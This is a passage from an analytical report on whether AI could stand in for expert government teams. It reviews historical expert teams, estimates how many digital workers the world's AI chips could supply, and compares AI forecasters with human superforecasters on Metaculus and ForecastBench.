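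The Taskforce also made mistakes. It committed £127 million to a factory in Braintree that never made a COVID-19 vaccine. Until September 2020, the bodies that ran vaccination programmes had no regular senior representative on its programme board. Bingham thought it had done only "very modestly" at preparing Britain for another pandemic, because nobody in government followed through on its plans.

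Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the public inquiry, published its findings on vaccines in April 2026. In her *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, she praises the "excellent work" of the Taskforce but lists it as one of several causes, along with decades of earlier research, Britain's system for running trials, the regulator's new methods and the government's willingness to pay before it knew what would work. She recommends a standing panel of pharmaceutical experts, so that the next government doesn't have to assemble one during an emergency.

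### Operation Warp Speed

The United States had far more money and a much larger market. Operation Warp Speed, which began in May 2020, paired Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at GSK, with Gustave Perna, an army general who specialised in supply. In *Developing Safe and Effective Covid Vaccines* (2020), Slaoui and his colleague Matthew Hepburn explained that they aimed to support two candidates from each of four types of vaccine. Their reasoning resembled that of Bingham and Dix, which suggests that many experienced people in the industry would have given similar advice.

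The American programme also used physical and legal power. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), army engineers oversaw factory expansions, officials sped up visas for foreign technicians, and the programme requested 16 defence staff to do quality control at two plants that could not hire quickly enough. Even so, companies had released only 63.7 million doses by the end of January 2021, about a third of the number due by the end of March.

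Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December 2020 but reached about 3 million. By then local staff, appointments and clinics were also scarce, and the national programme had largely left these to the states.

### Economists in Chile

The Chicago-trained economists in Chile changed a whole economy, over a much longer period. In 1956 the Catholic University of Chile agreed to send students, with US government funding, to the University of Chicago, whose economists were known for preferring markets to state planning. Juan Gabriel Valdés, in *Pinochet's Economists* (1995), describes how the graduates came home, took over the teaching of economics at the Catholic University and had very little influence on policy for years. When some of them worked on a programme for Jorge Alessandri, a conservative candidate in the 1970 presidential election, his circle found their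 ideas too drastic.

Their chance came after the military seized power in September 1973. The economists had prepared a plan, known as "The Brick" because of its thickness, and General Augusto Pinochet gave them full backing in 1975. They freed prices, sold state companies and cut the average import tariff from above 90 per cent to 10 per cent. Inflation, which had exceeded 500 per cent in 1973, fell to about 30 per cent by 1980.

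They also made a serious error in 1979, when Sergio de Castro, the finance minister and a leading member of the group, fixed the peso against the dollar while the law kept raising wages in line with past inflation. Chilean goods became too expensive abroad, and companies borrowed heavily in dollars. When the policy collapsed in 1982, the economy shrank by about 14 per cent. Later ministers corrected the mistake, and the elected governments that followed Pinochet kept much of the market system.

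Whether the economists succeeded depends partly on how one weighs growth against inequality and the nature of the regime they served. The dictatorship had banned political parties and imprisoned, tortured and killed opponents. People who lost their jobs in the reforms had few safe ways to object, so the economists could move quickly but heard less about what was going wrong.

### A digital team in the British government

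In 2011 the British government set up the Government Digital Service, a unit of designers and programmers. Francis Maude, the minister for the Cabinet Office, strongly supported it, and it could block large technology projects that other departments proposed. In October 2012 it replaced the government's two main public websites with GOV.UK, which its own staff had built. Hundreds of other official sites later moved there.

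The same unit did badly with Verify, a system meant to let people prove their identity online to any department. Technical skill had been enough to build a better website, but Verify also depended on other departments' data and on their agreeing to give up or adapt their own systems, which several large ones would not do. Maude had left the Cabinet Office in 2015, and his successors gave the unit less support. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into Verify* (2019) found that 3.6 million people had signed up by February 2019, against a target of 25 million by 2020. The unit had expected 90 per cent of attempts to confirm an identity to succeed, but 48 per cent did.

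### Vietnam

Robert McNamara, US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, had taught at Harvard Business School, applied statistics to bombing operations in the Second World War and been president of Ford. He filled the Pentagon with talented young economists and mathematicians. McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, had run Harvard's largest faculty at 34. With their advice, President Lyndon Johnson raised American troop numbers in Vietnam from about 23,000 at the end of 1964 to more than 500,000 in 1968. The side the United States supported lost the war, which killed about 58,000 Americans and at least a million Vietnamese.

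The military strategy was attrition, which meant killing enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them. Commanders therefore reported a "body count" after each battle. Many of the counts were wrong. For *The War Managers* (1977), the retired general Douglas Kinnard surveyed army generals who had served in Vietnam, and 61 per cent of those who replied said the counts were often inflated. Officers had reason to exaggerate because their superiors judged them by these counts.

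The strategy would have failed even with accurate counts. It assumed that more American troops would cause more enemy losses, but the communist forces usually chose when to fight. If their losses rose too high, they could avoid battle until they recovered. The body count also did not measure how many deaths North Vietnam's leaders would accept, or whether villagers thought the South Vietnamese government was worth defending.

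McNamara's own analysts discovered the first of these faults. In May 1967 Alain Enthoven, the economist who led the Pentagon's systems analysis office, told him that the size of the American force had little effect on the enemy's loss rate. Enthoven and his colleague Wayne Smith argued in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971) that their office had played no important part in the original decisions and that the war had suffered from too little analysis. They had an interest in saying so, but the record broadly supports them about their office's role. It is therefore too simple to blame the disaster on experts using statistics.

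The leaders also had doubts about whether they were winning. In a memorandum of November 1965, McNamara advised Johnson to plan for about 400,000 troops by the end of 1966. He put the odds at about even that the war would still be undecided in early 1967 despite the extra troops, with more men fighting on both sides. His forecast was fairly good, but he recommended the troops anyway because he and Johnson thought that withdrawal would be worse.

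Colleagues could have challenged that judgement but mostly failed to, partly because a government full of brilliant generalists was short of experts on the region. McNamara admitted in his memoir *In Retrospect* (1995) that he and his colleagues knew little about Vietnam and had few specialists to consult. The State Department had driven out its leading experts on China in the 1950s, after politicians accused them of sympathy with communism.

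Some officials did object. George Ball, the second most senior official in the State Department, argued in 1964 and 1965 that the United States should cut its losses in Vietnam. James Thomson, who had worked in the White House, wrote in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968) that Ball had little effect because his colleagues treated him as the resident devil's advocate. They could hear him out, feel that they had considered the other side and carry on. Other doubters kept quiet to preserve their influence for later arguments. *Dereliction of Duty* (1997), by the historian and army officer H. R. McMaster, adds that Johnson wanted to avoid a public debate that might endanger his domestic reforms, and that the heads of the armed forces did not tell Johnson plainly how many troops they thought the war would take.

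More analysts might have found the flaw in the attrition strategy in 1965, before most of the troops had arrived, which is a point in favour of abundant expertise. But Johnson already had Ball's warnings and McNamara's pessimistic estimate of the odds when he chose to escalate, so another accurate memorandum probably would not have changed his mind.

### How far to trust these cases

People write books about expert teams that succeeded and a few that failed spectacularly, but forget the many whose reports nobody used. This can make success look much more common than it is. Suppose 30 of every 100 teams succeed, and historians remember nine in ten of the successes but only one in ten of the failures. They will remember 27 successes and 7 failures, and a reader will conclude that such teams succeed 79 per cent of the time.

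The accounts also come mostly from the people involved. Bingham is the main source on what the civil service lacked, and Sykes, who praised the Taskforce in 2020, became its chair the next year. When the government reviewed the Taskforce favourably, it was assessing its own work. These accounts may well be right, but an official whom Bingham overruled might have given a different one.

A harder problem is that leaders tend to call in a team when they are already willing to act. Johnson wanted vaccines quickly and was ready to pay for them before Bingham arrived. Drug companies were also racing to develop them because they stood to make enormous profits. A less gifted team with the same money and backing might have done nearly as well. Chance also played a part, since Vallance, the chief scientist, happened to have worked in the drug industry. When the public inquiry asked whether the Taskforce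 would have existed under a different chief scientist, Jones said she was not sure she could answer.

We can't know what would have happened in 2020 without the Taskforce, but some cases allow a partial comparison because the team stayed much the same while its backing changed. The Chilean economists had similar ideas in 1970 and 1975 but could put them into practice only when Pinochet supported them. The Government Digital Service had able staff for both GOV.UK and Verify, but did much worse with Verify, which depended on departments it could not command. Bingham's team recommended both vaccines and antibodies, and ministers bought only the vaccines. In each case, expertise made a large difference only when someone with power wanted what the experts proposed.

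This counts against the idea that supplying experts would be enough to improve government. Experts still matter when the backing exists, as the waste on protective equipment shows. The table separates what each team supplied from what a machine could in principle supply, on the generous assumption that the machine would do the work as well as the people did.

| Team | What it supplied | What a machine could in principle supply | What would still have to come from elsewhere |
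|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine Taskforce | Assessment of vaccines, knowledge of manufacturing, industry contacts, negotiation | Screening of 190 candidates, checks on company data, business cases, draft contracts | Companies' trust and private data, the prime minister's backing, public money |
| Operation Warp Speed | Choice of vaccines, industrial planning, military logistics | Comparison of candidates, production schedules, early warning of shortages | Factories, technicians, legal powers, local clinics |
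| Chicago-trained economists in Chile | A detailed programme, shared training, people ready to run ministries | Economic analysis, draft laws, tests of policies such as the fixed exchange rate | Political authority, consent, a choice about who should bear the costs |
| Government Digital Service | Design, programming, control over other departments' technology spending | Most of the programming, much of the design and testing | Departments' cooperation and data, a minister willing to overrule them |
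| McNamara and his analysts | Statistics, budgeting, comparison of military options | The same analysis sooner, including the flaw in the attrition strategy | Honest reports from the field, knowledge of Vietnamese politics that nobody had written down, a president willing to change course |

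## How many workers the installed AI chips could supply

The second premise of the argument is that the AI chips already installed could supply many thousands of teams the size of Britain's Vaccine Taskforce. Nobody can count AI workers directly, so researchers estimate their number by division:

*workers = compute available for inference ÷ compute that one worker needs*

In this calculation, a digital worker is the amount of AI activity that does as much work as one person does in an eight-hour day, counting only tasks the AI can do. Chips run 24 hours a day, so a chip that works as fast as one person supplies three digital workers.

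Companies use many kinds of AI chip, so adding them up requires a common unit. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research organisation Epoch AI, measures capacity in H100-equivalents. The H100, made by Nvidia, was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents because it can perform that many times as many 8-bit calculations a second. The comparison uses theoretical top speeds, which chips rarely reach in use. In the calculations that follow, a "chip" is one H100-equivalent.

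### Four measures of a day's work

Some forecasters assume that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and divide the number of operations the chips can perform each second by that figure. This method is convenient for imagining systems that do not exist yet. But the brain's true figure is very uncertain, and it hardly matters for existing systems. For example, the number of memos the chips can produce depends on how many operations a language model needs to draft one, even if a brain would use more.

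Another method compares the number of tokens a model generates with the number of words a person thinks. An Epoch AI analysis from October 2025 used a figure of about 380 words a minute for human thought, which comes to about 182,000 words, or 240,000 tokens, over eight hours. This method is weak because it assumes that a model's token does as much work as a token of human thought. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, translates a document using far fewer tokens than a human translator's thoughts would fill.

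A third method counts the tokens AI uses to complete a task. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. That is between 3 and 33 times the figure based on thinking speed. This is the best of these measures because it is based on completed work, but the tasks all involved software, not policy.

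The number of workers can also be estimated a fourth way, from price. At $10 per million tokens of output, GPT-5 would do the hour-long task for $1 to $10, while Epoch AI puts a software engineer's pay for that hour at $50 to $100. A digital worker therefore costs $8 to $80 per eight-hour day. A ministry can divide its budget by this figure to estimate how many it could afford, without chip data. But the price includes the seller's profit, and it would rise if many large buyers arrived at once.

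### Forecasts from before GPT-5

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made one of the first estimates when GPT-4 was OpenAI's latest model. He reasoned that the chips that trained a model can run it afterwards. He estimated that training GPT-4 took about 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days, so the chips performed about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. If each token required 10¹² operations, they could produce 3 million tokens a second, enough to run 300,000 copies of GPT-4 at 10 tokens a second each.

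Davidson expected 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. He assumed that each new model would take ten times as many operations per token as the last, but that OpenAI would have a hundred times as much compute to train it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was more optimistic about costs. In June 2024 he argued that the cost per token would stay roughly flat because efficiency gains would offset the models' growth. He predicted "perhaps 100 million human-equivalents" once AI could do the work of a human professional. Four months later Dario Amodei wrote that by about 2027 the chips that trained a model could run millions of copies of it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He summarized this estimate as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

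### The calculation for OpenAI

By October 2025 GPT-5 was in wide use, so Epoch AI could base its estimate on a working system. It estimated from press reports that OpenAI had about 1.1 million chips, of which 44 per cent, or 480,000, were running models for users. The rest were used for research and training.

An H100 can in theory perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so 480,000 of them could do roughly 8 × 10²⁵ in a day. In practice, chips sit idle much of the time while data arrives from memory. Epoch AI assumed they achieve between 5 and 30 per cent of their top speed, which leaves around 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs between 100 billion and 600 billion operations for each token. On these assumptions, OpenAI could produce between 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens a day.

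Epoch AI also estimated output from the number of messages people send. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier, and that growth rate suggested about 4 billion a day by September. If the average message takes 4,000 tokens, the total is 16 trillion tokens a day. Companies that connect their own software to OpenAI's models might add another quarter, bringing the total to 20 trillion. A chat reply of 4,000 tokens, or 3,000 words, would be very long, though a model may also write out reasoning the user never reads.

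Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI saw some support for this figure in Google's models, which were processing about 35 trillion tokens a day. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Google's total very likely includes the text its models read as well as the text they write, as Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) later pointed out. If the models read eight tokens for every one they write, Google's output was about 4 trillion tokens a day.

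The last step is to divide the 19 trillion tokens by a worker's daily use:

- At 240,000 tokens, the thinking-speed figure, OpenAI could run about 80 million digital workers.
- At 800,000 tokens, the low end of the task-based range, it could run 24 million.
- At 8 million tokens, the high end, it could run 2.4 million.

Weighing these together, Epoch AI arrived at a median estimate of 7 million workers, which implies about 2.7 million tokens per worker per day. The median is only a rough guide, because the 90 per cent interval runs from 400,000 to around 300 million workers, a factor of about 750.

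Epoch AI then compared its estimate of 7 million with the result of the brain method, but miscalculated the gap. Spread over a day, 10²⁵ operations come to about 1.2 × 10²⁰ a second, enough for roughly 100,000 brains at 10¹⁵ operations a second each. Epoch AI called this around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but it is only about 70 times smaller. Even that overstates the gap, because it counts brains working around the clock. Counted in eight-hour days, OpenAI's chips match about 350,000 people, which is 20 times smaller than 7 million.

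### Rival estimates in one unit

Expressing these estimates as workers per chip makes them easier to compare and to apply elsewhere. Epoch AI's median estimate implies about 15 eight-hour workers per inference chip (7 million ÷ 480,000). If a chip instead does two hours of human work every hour, it does 48 hours of work a day, as much as six eight-hour workers.

The price method divides a compute budget by the daily price of a worker. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) says the company split its compute about evenly between inference and research that year. The inference half comes to about $22 million a day, which would pay for between 270,000 and 2.7 million workers at $8 to $80 each per day. The true number should be higher,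 because OpenAI runs its models at cost rather than at list prices.

| Method | What one worker needs | Digital workers at OpenAI, 2025 | Workers per inference chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain operations | 10¹⁵ operations a second for eight hours | 350,000 | 0.7 |
| Price | $8 to $80 a day | 270,000 to 2.7 million | 0.6 to 6 |
| Two hours of human work per chip-hour | 4 chip-hours a day | 2.9 million | 6 |
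| Tokens used on tasks | 800,000 to 8 million tokens a day | 2.4 to 24 million | 5 to 50 |
| Epoch AI's combined median | About 2.7 million tokens a day | 7 million | 15 |
| Thinking speed | 240,000 tokens a day | 80 million | 165 |

The older forecasts count copies of a model, which also need converting into workers. One of Davidson's copies, writing 10 tokens a second without a break, produces 864,000 tokens a day. That is as much thinking as 3.6 people do, but only about a third of a digital worker at Epoch AI's median. His 300,000 copies of GPT-4 therefore amount to 1.1 million workers by the first measure and about 100,000 by the second. Each of Amodei's copies, running day and night, does the work of 30 people at ten times human speed and 300 people at a hundred times, so a million copies would equal 30 million to 300 million workers.

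Davidson's forecast of three million copies of GPT-5 was too low. That many copies would have produced 2.6 trillion tokens a day, about a seventh of what Epoch AI estimated OpenAI was producing in 2025. He had expected GPT-5 to need 10¹³ operations per token, but the real figure is probably below even the 10¹² he assumed for GPT-4. Aschenbrenner's assumption that costs would stay flat was much closer on this point.

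### From one company to the world

OpenAI has a small share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* (2026) used a world total of 20.2 million chips for 31 March 2026. If half of them ran inference and each of those supplied 15 workers, the world had capacity for about 150 million digital workers. Scaling up Epoch AI's interval for OpenAI in the same way gives a range of about 8 million to about 6 billion.

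The stock has roughly doubled since then. Companies had bought about 16 million chips by the end of September 2025 and 20 million by the end of December, according to Epoch AI. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year. If that year ended in September 2026, the stock had grown from 16 million to about 42 million by then.

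Projecting from quarterly sales gives a similar figure. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that these sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. They reached about 4 million chips in the last quarter of 2025. At that growth rate, the next three quarters would add about 5 million, 6.3 million and 8 million, bringing the total to 39 million.

Liang's (2026) *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* implies a higher total of 44 million chips worldwide. It reported that some 60 large sites held 12 million chips, or about 27 per cent of the world's deployed compute. This estimate deserves less weight because some of the sites were still under construction, and Epoch AI had counted only 5.2 million working chips at large sites in March.

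About 40 million chips is therefore a reasonable estimate both of sales by the end of September 2026 and of the number running in December, since installation can take around three months. If half of them run inference and each of those supplies 15 digital workers, the median rises to about 290 million workers. The bounds become 17 million and more than 12 billion. The upper bound is larger than the human population, which mainly shows how imprecise this method is.

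The new median may be too low. Li found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw compute grew 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents measure how fast a chip calculates, but memory often limits how fast an agent runs, and newer systems have improved more at running agents than at raw calculation. Each H100-equivalent may therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as it did a year earlier. That would bring the total to around 510 million workers, if newer models use no more tokens for the same work.

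A more detailed hardware model from Epoch AI provides an independent check. It estimates how much text the world's Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model that anyone can download. These chips made up about 40 per cent of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Calibrating the hardware model against 111 measured runs lowered the estimated output of each GB200 rack by more than a third.

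The number of workers depended heavily on how much the model had to read. When it read 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 it wrote, the chips could produce 20 billion tokens of output a second, enough for 640 million digital workers at 2.7 million tokens per worker per day. With 25,000 tokens of reading, which is typical of AI agents that write software, output fell to 6 billion tokens a second, enough for 190 million workers. With 128,000, it fell to 500 million tokens a second, enough for 16 million workers.

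The middle figure is close to the 150 million above, although the two calculations are based on different chips and different amounts of inference. The lowest figure may be the most relevant to government, because chips are least efficient at work like that of an analyst who has to read and understand a long evidence file before writing two pages.

### Enough for a policy staff?

The British civil service employs about 550,000 people. If 7 per cent make policy, that is 38,500 officials. To run the same number of digital workers, the government would need about 2,600 chips at Epoch AI's median, or 6,400 at six workers per chip. With the heavy reading in the Kimi calculation, each chip would supply about two workers, so the government would need about 19,000. At the low end of Epoch AI's interval, where a chip supplies less than one worker, it would need 46,000.

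Both 2,600 and 46,000 chips are small fractions of the world's 40 million. Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, contains about 300,000. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1 and part of a neighbouring site. That is at most $50,000 a year per chip. At that rate, the British government would pay about $130 million a year for 2,600 chips and $2.3 billion for 46,000. The price method, which assumes 220 working days at $8 to $80 a day, gives $68 million to $680 million a year. The human staff costs nearly $4 billion a year if each official costs $100,000, including pension and office space.

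So the number of chips is not the main constraint on matching Britain's policy staff, even if Epoch AI's median is about 17 times too high, partly because policy-making has never employed many people. Epoch AI was studying economic growth, and 7 million workers are few compared with a world workforce hundreds of times larger, but they are more than a government department could brief.

The supply of chips would start to matter if governments wanted many more digital workers than they have officials, or if every government wanted them. Giving every British policy official a hundred digital workers would take about 260,000 chips at the median, somewhat fewer than Colossus 1 has. At the low bound it would take 4.6 million chips, more than a tenth of the world's supply. If the rest of the world had as many policy officials per person as Britain, there would be about 4.6 million officials. Matching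 them one for one would take 310,000 chips at the median and 5.5 million at the low bound. The claim that AI could match today's policy staff in number is therefore much safer than the claim that it could give each official many digital workers.

### What the count leaves out

A digital worker can do only the tasks that AI can do, so 38,500 digital workers could not fully replace 38,500 officials. If AI could do 60 per cent of the hours in a policy job, 23,100 digital workers could do that work, but the other 40 per cent would still occupy 15,400 people, however many chips were installed. The 60 per cent is only an illustration, since the real share depends on how well the systems do the work.

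Hard work also takes more tokens. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about 1 million tokens of output per employee per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend $300 a day on AI, enough for about 5 million tokens of output from Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model. These employees still do their own jobs, so a few million tokens a day may do only part of one worker's job.

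Use is also rising quickly among people with the most access. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was recently doubling about every month. Six doublings would multiply tokens per worker by 64. At that level of use, Britain's 38,500 digital workers would need about 170,000 chips at the median, less than 1 per cent of the 20 million assumed to be running inference. At the low bound they would need 3 million.

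The number of workers is a poor guide to how soon any one of them will finish. Epoch AI roughly estimates that users find a model acceptable if it writes at least 35 tokens a second. At that speed, a single agent would take 21 hours to write the 2.7 million tokens that make up one digital worker's day. Several agents can share a job that divides easily, such as screening candidate vaccines, but adding agents won't speed up a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last. Amodei's copies, at 10 to 100 times human speed, would be far more useful in an emergency than the same number of slow ones.

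In addition, most of the world's AI chips are used for other work. Google and Meta use many of theirs to recommend videos, posts and advertisements, and others generate images or run models for biology and robotics. At the end of 2025, the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) together used about 6.1 million chips, according to Epoch AI's median estimates. If half of those ran inference, they could supply about 45 million digital workers. That figure is a better guide to how many copies of the strongest models were available at the time, though nearly all of that capacity was already serving paying or free users.

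Competition for AI computing capacity has increased. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply them was growing 3.4-fold. By then Anthropic had lowered its customers' usage limits at busy times, and the price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30 per cent since the start of the year. A finance ministry could outbid other users for a few thousand chips in an ordinary month. In a pandemic, hospitals, drug companies and a hundred other governments would want more chips at the same time. A government that expected to rely on AI in an emergency would therefore have to reserve capacity beforehand, much as it stockpiles masks.

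Most governments would also have to rent computing power from abroad. About 72 per cent of the compute shipped since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If the remaining 18 per cent applies to a stock of 40 million chips, all other countries together have about 7 million.

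## How AI systems compare with experts on the work of government

A government that can rent tens of thousands of digital workers still needs to know whether one of them is as good as the epidemiologist or trade lawyer it lacks. This is easiest to judge for predictions, which can be checked against what happens, so researchers know much more about how well AI systems predict than about how well they advise. A forecast that a ceasefire will last until June can be checked in June, but historians may argue for decades about whether the government should have sought the ceasefire at all.

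### How well people forecast

Every policy adviser makes forecasts, if only implicitly. An adviser who recommends raising a tax, for example, assumes something about how taxpayers will react. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, collected political forecasts from experts over many years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Specialists struggled to predict events in their own field better than experts from other fields. They also struggled to beat base rates (how often such an event has happened in the past) when they predicted changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators.

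*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. The researchers reject some reviewers' conclusion that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. However, the samples were small, and the study crudely defined a specialist as someone with postgraduate training who saw the topic as central to their professional identity.

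If expertise means doing reliably better than an able generalist, the border specialists had little of it on this question, despite their knowledge of borders. For some forecasts, then, the expertise a government lacks is skill at forecasting rather than knowledge of the subject.

Tetlock and his colleagues later found many accurate forecasters. Between 2011 and 2015, the research agency of the American intelligence services ran forecasting tournaments on more than 500 questions about world events. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes how their team, the Good Judgment Project, won by recruiting thousands of volunteers, training them in probability and putting them into groups. The project called the top 2 per cent of its forecasters each year "superforecasters". They stayed accurate in later years, so luck can't explain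 most of their success. The behaviour that best predicted accuracy was how often forecasters updated their beliefs.

The tournaments used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecaster's probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave Bashar al-Assad a 60 per cent chance of staying in power in Syria until the end of 2016 scored (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, because he stayed. If he had fallen, the score would have been 0.6² = 0.36. A forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

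AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes Tetlock as saying that the project scored 25 or 30 per cent better than a prediction market of professional analysts who had access to classified information. But when the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics on 38 questions, the two groups did about equally well. Even so, an AI system that matches superforecasters forecasts well, probably better than most government offices do now.

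### Models against the best forecasters

The forecasting website Metaculus runs the most direct comparison. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a tournament in early 2026 in which AI "bots" and a team of ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, answered the same 99 questions. A bot is a program that searches for news, puts the question to one or more language models and submits a probability. Metaculus picked a team of the ten best bots using a separate set of questions, so that no bot could get in through luck on the shared ones. The questions included the average American petrol price in April and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March.

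The two teams' scores depend on the probability that each gave to what actually happened:

*score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)*

A negative score means the professionals did better. The last column illustrates each result with an example in which the professionals gave a 60 per cent chance to an outcome that happened. It shows the probability the bots would have had to give that outcome to earn their average score.

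| Tournament | Bots' average score | Bots' probability when professionals said 60% |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

The last result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026). The difference in the summer was so small that two equally good teams would show one at least that large about 94 per cent of the time. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot. But a ministry would not need a secret system to get close to them, since hobbyists built seven of the top ten bots in the spring, mostly from commercial models. More computing power also helped, as all eight models that Metaculus tested did better with more reasoning before each answer.

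ForecastBench, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs, gives a similar result on weaker evidence. It has "dataset" questions, which a program generates from economic, weather and other records, and "market" questions, which come from prediction platforms. Its Brier Index converts the Brier score to a percentage:

*Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)*

In April 2026 superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions and the best AI system scored 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. On this scale, a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always says 50 per cent gets 50. The scores correspond to Brier scores of 0.039 and 0.059, so the AI's error was about 50 per cent larger. Around the same time, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that AI would match superforecasters overall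 in November.

In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. However, failing to detect a difference does not prove that none exists. For the best Google DeepMind entry, the institute calculated a p-value of 0.14, meaning that a system as good as the superforecasters would fall at least this far behind by chance about one time in seven. This is weak evidence that the entry is worse than the superforecasters, and it hardly shows that the two are equal.

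Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had answered ForecastBench's questions only once, in 2024, working largely alone and with little chance to update. The institute compares them with newer systems, which answered different questions, by estimating how hard each question was. This adjustment affects the scores substantially. According to *The copier line*, a reanalysis of the data, the superforecasters' published score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts. That score also rested on only 57 questions. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

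Another objection, which matters more for governments, is that some models are given the current market price before they answer a market question and copy it. GPT-4.5 submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment complained that nobody had explored whether the top-ranked systems forecast independently or merely combine market prices. A finance ministry can look up the market forecast for the next interest rate decision without an AI, but it needs help with questions on which nobody is trading, such as whether a neighbouring country's coalition will survive a pension reform.

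In the Metaculus tournament, professionals and bots answer the same questions at about the same time, so the bots are not compared with old human forecasts. In July Good Judgment cited Metaculus as evidence that the professionals led by a large margin. They did in 2025, but their lead had nearly disappeared by the spring. The best AI systems now appear to be about as good as the best human forecasters at clearly worded questions that resolve within a few months.

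Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because these events depend too much on chance and people already predict them nearly as well as possible. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* treats this prediction as a good test of how far AI can surpass people elsewhere. The argument for substitution holds whether or not the prediction is right, because AI only has to match the missing expert. If it does, its lower price is a large advantage. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, paid $8 and waited five minutes for an AI forecast of whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. A team of human superforecasters would have cost tens of thousands of dollars and taken weeks.

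### What a good forecast leaves out

These tests cover one part of an adviser's job, estimating how likely an event is after somebody else has chosen the event and worded the question. In trials, Good Judgment's staff found that AI systems wrote poor questions on complex topics. The questions relied on data that didn't exist, left the conditions for a "yes" ambiguous and missed the politics that made a question useful. The company has an interest in finding such faults, but they are easy to recognise.

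Long-range and unusual questions also remain largely untested. Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to agree on a verified slowdown of AI development, and their estimates were 1 per cent and 2.2 per cent. He had hoped for much higher figures and decided that the question was too unusual for such systems to handle well. He admitted that this looked bad, since he was rejecting their forecasts the first time they conflicted with his views, but it is too early to tell whether he was wrong to do so.

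Even an accurate probability may not help much. Robert de Neufville, a skilled forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, points out in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that decision-makers need to know why something is likely and what would make it less so. They also have to compare options. If a minister asks what will happen to infections if schools close and if they stay open, only the forecast for the option chosen can be tested.

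De Neufville has nevertheless changed his mind about how much judgement forecasting requires. In 2025 he thought language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks that human forecasters often use judgement as a shortcut because a full analysis would take too long, and that AI can do the full analysis. One system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question and checked Vatican newsletters to answer another. If he is right, some of what governments call judgement is a substitute for analysis that nobody has had time to do.

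### Professional documents

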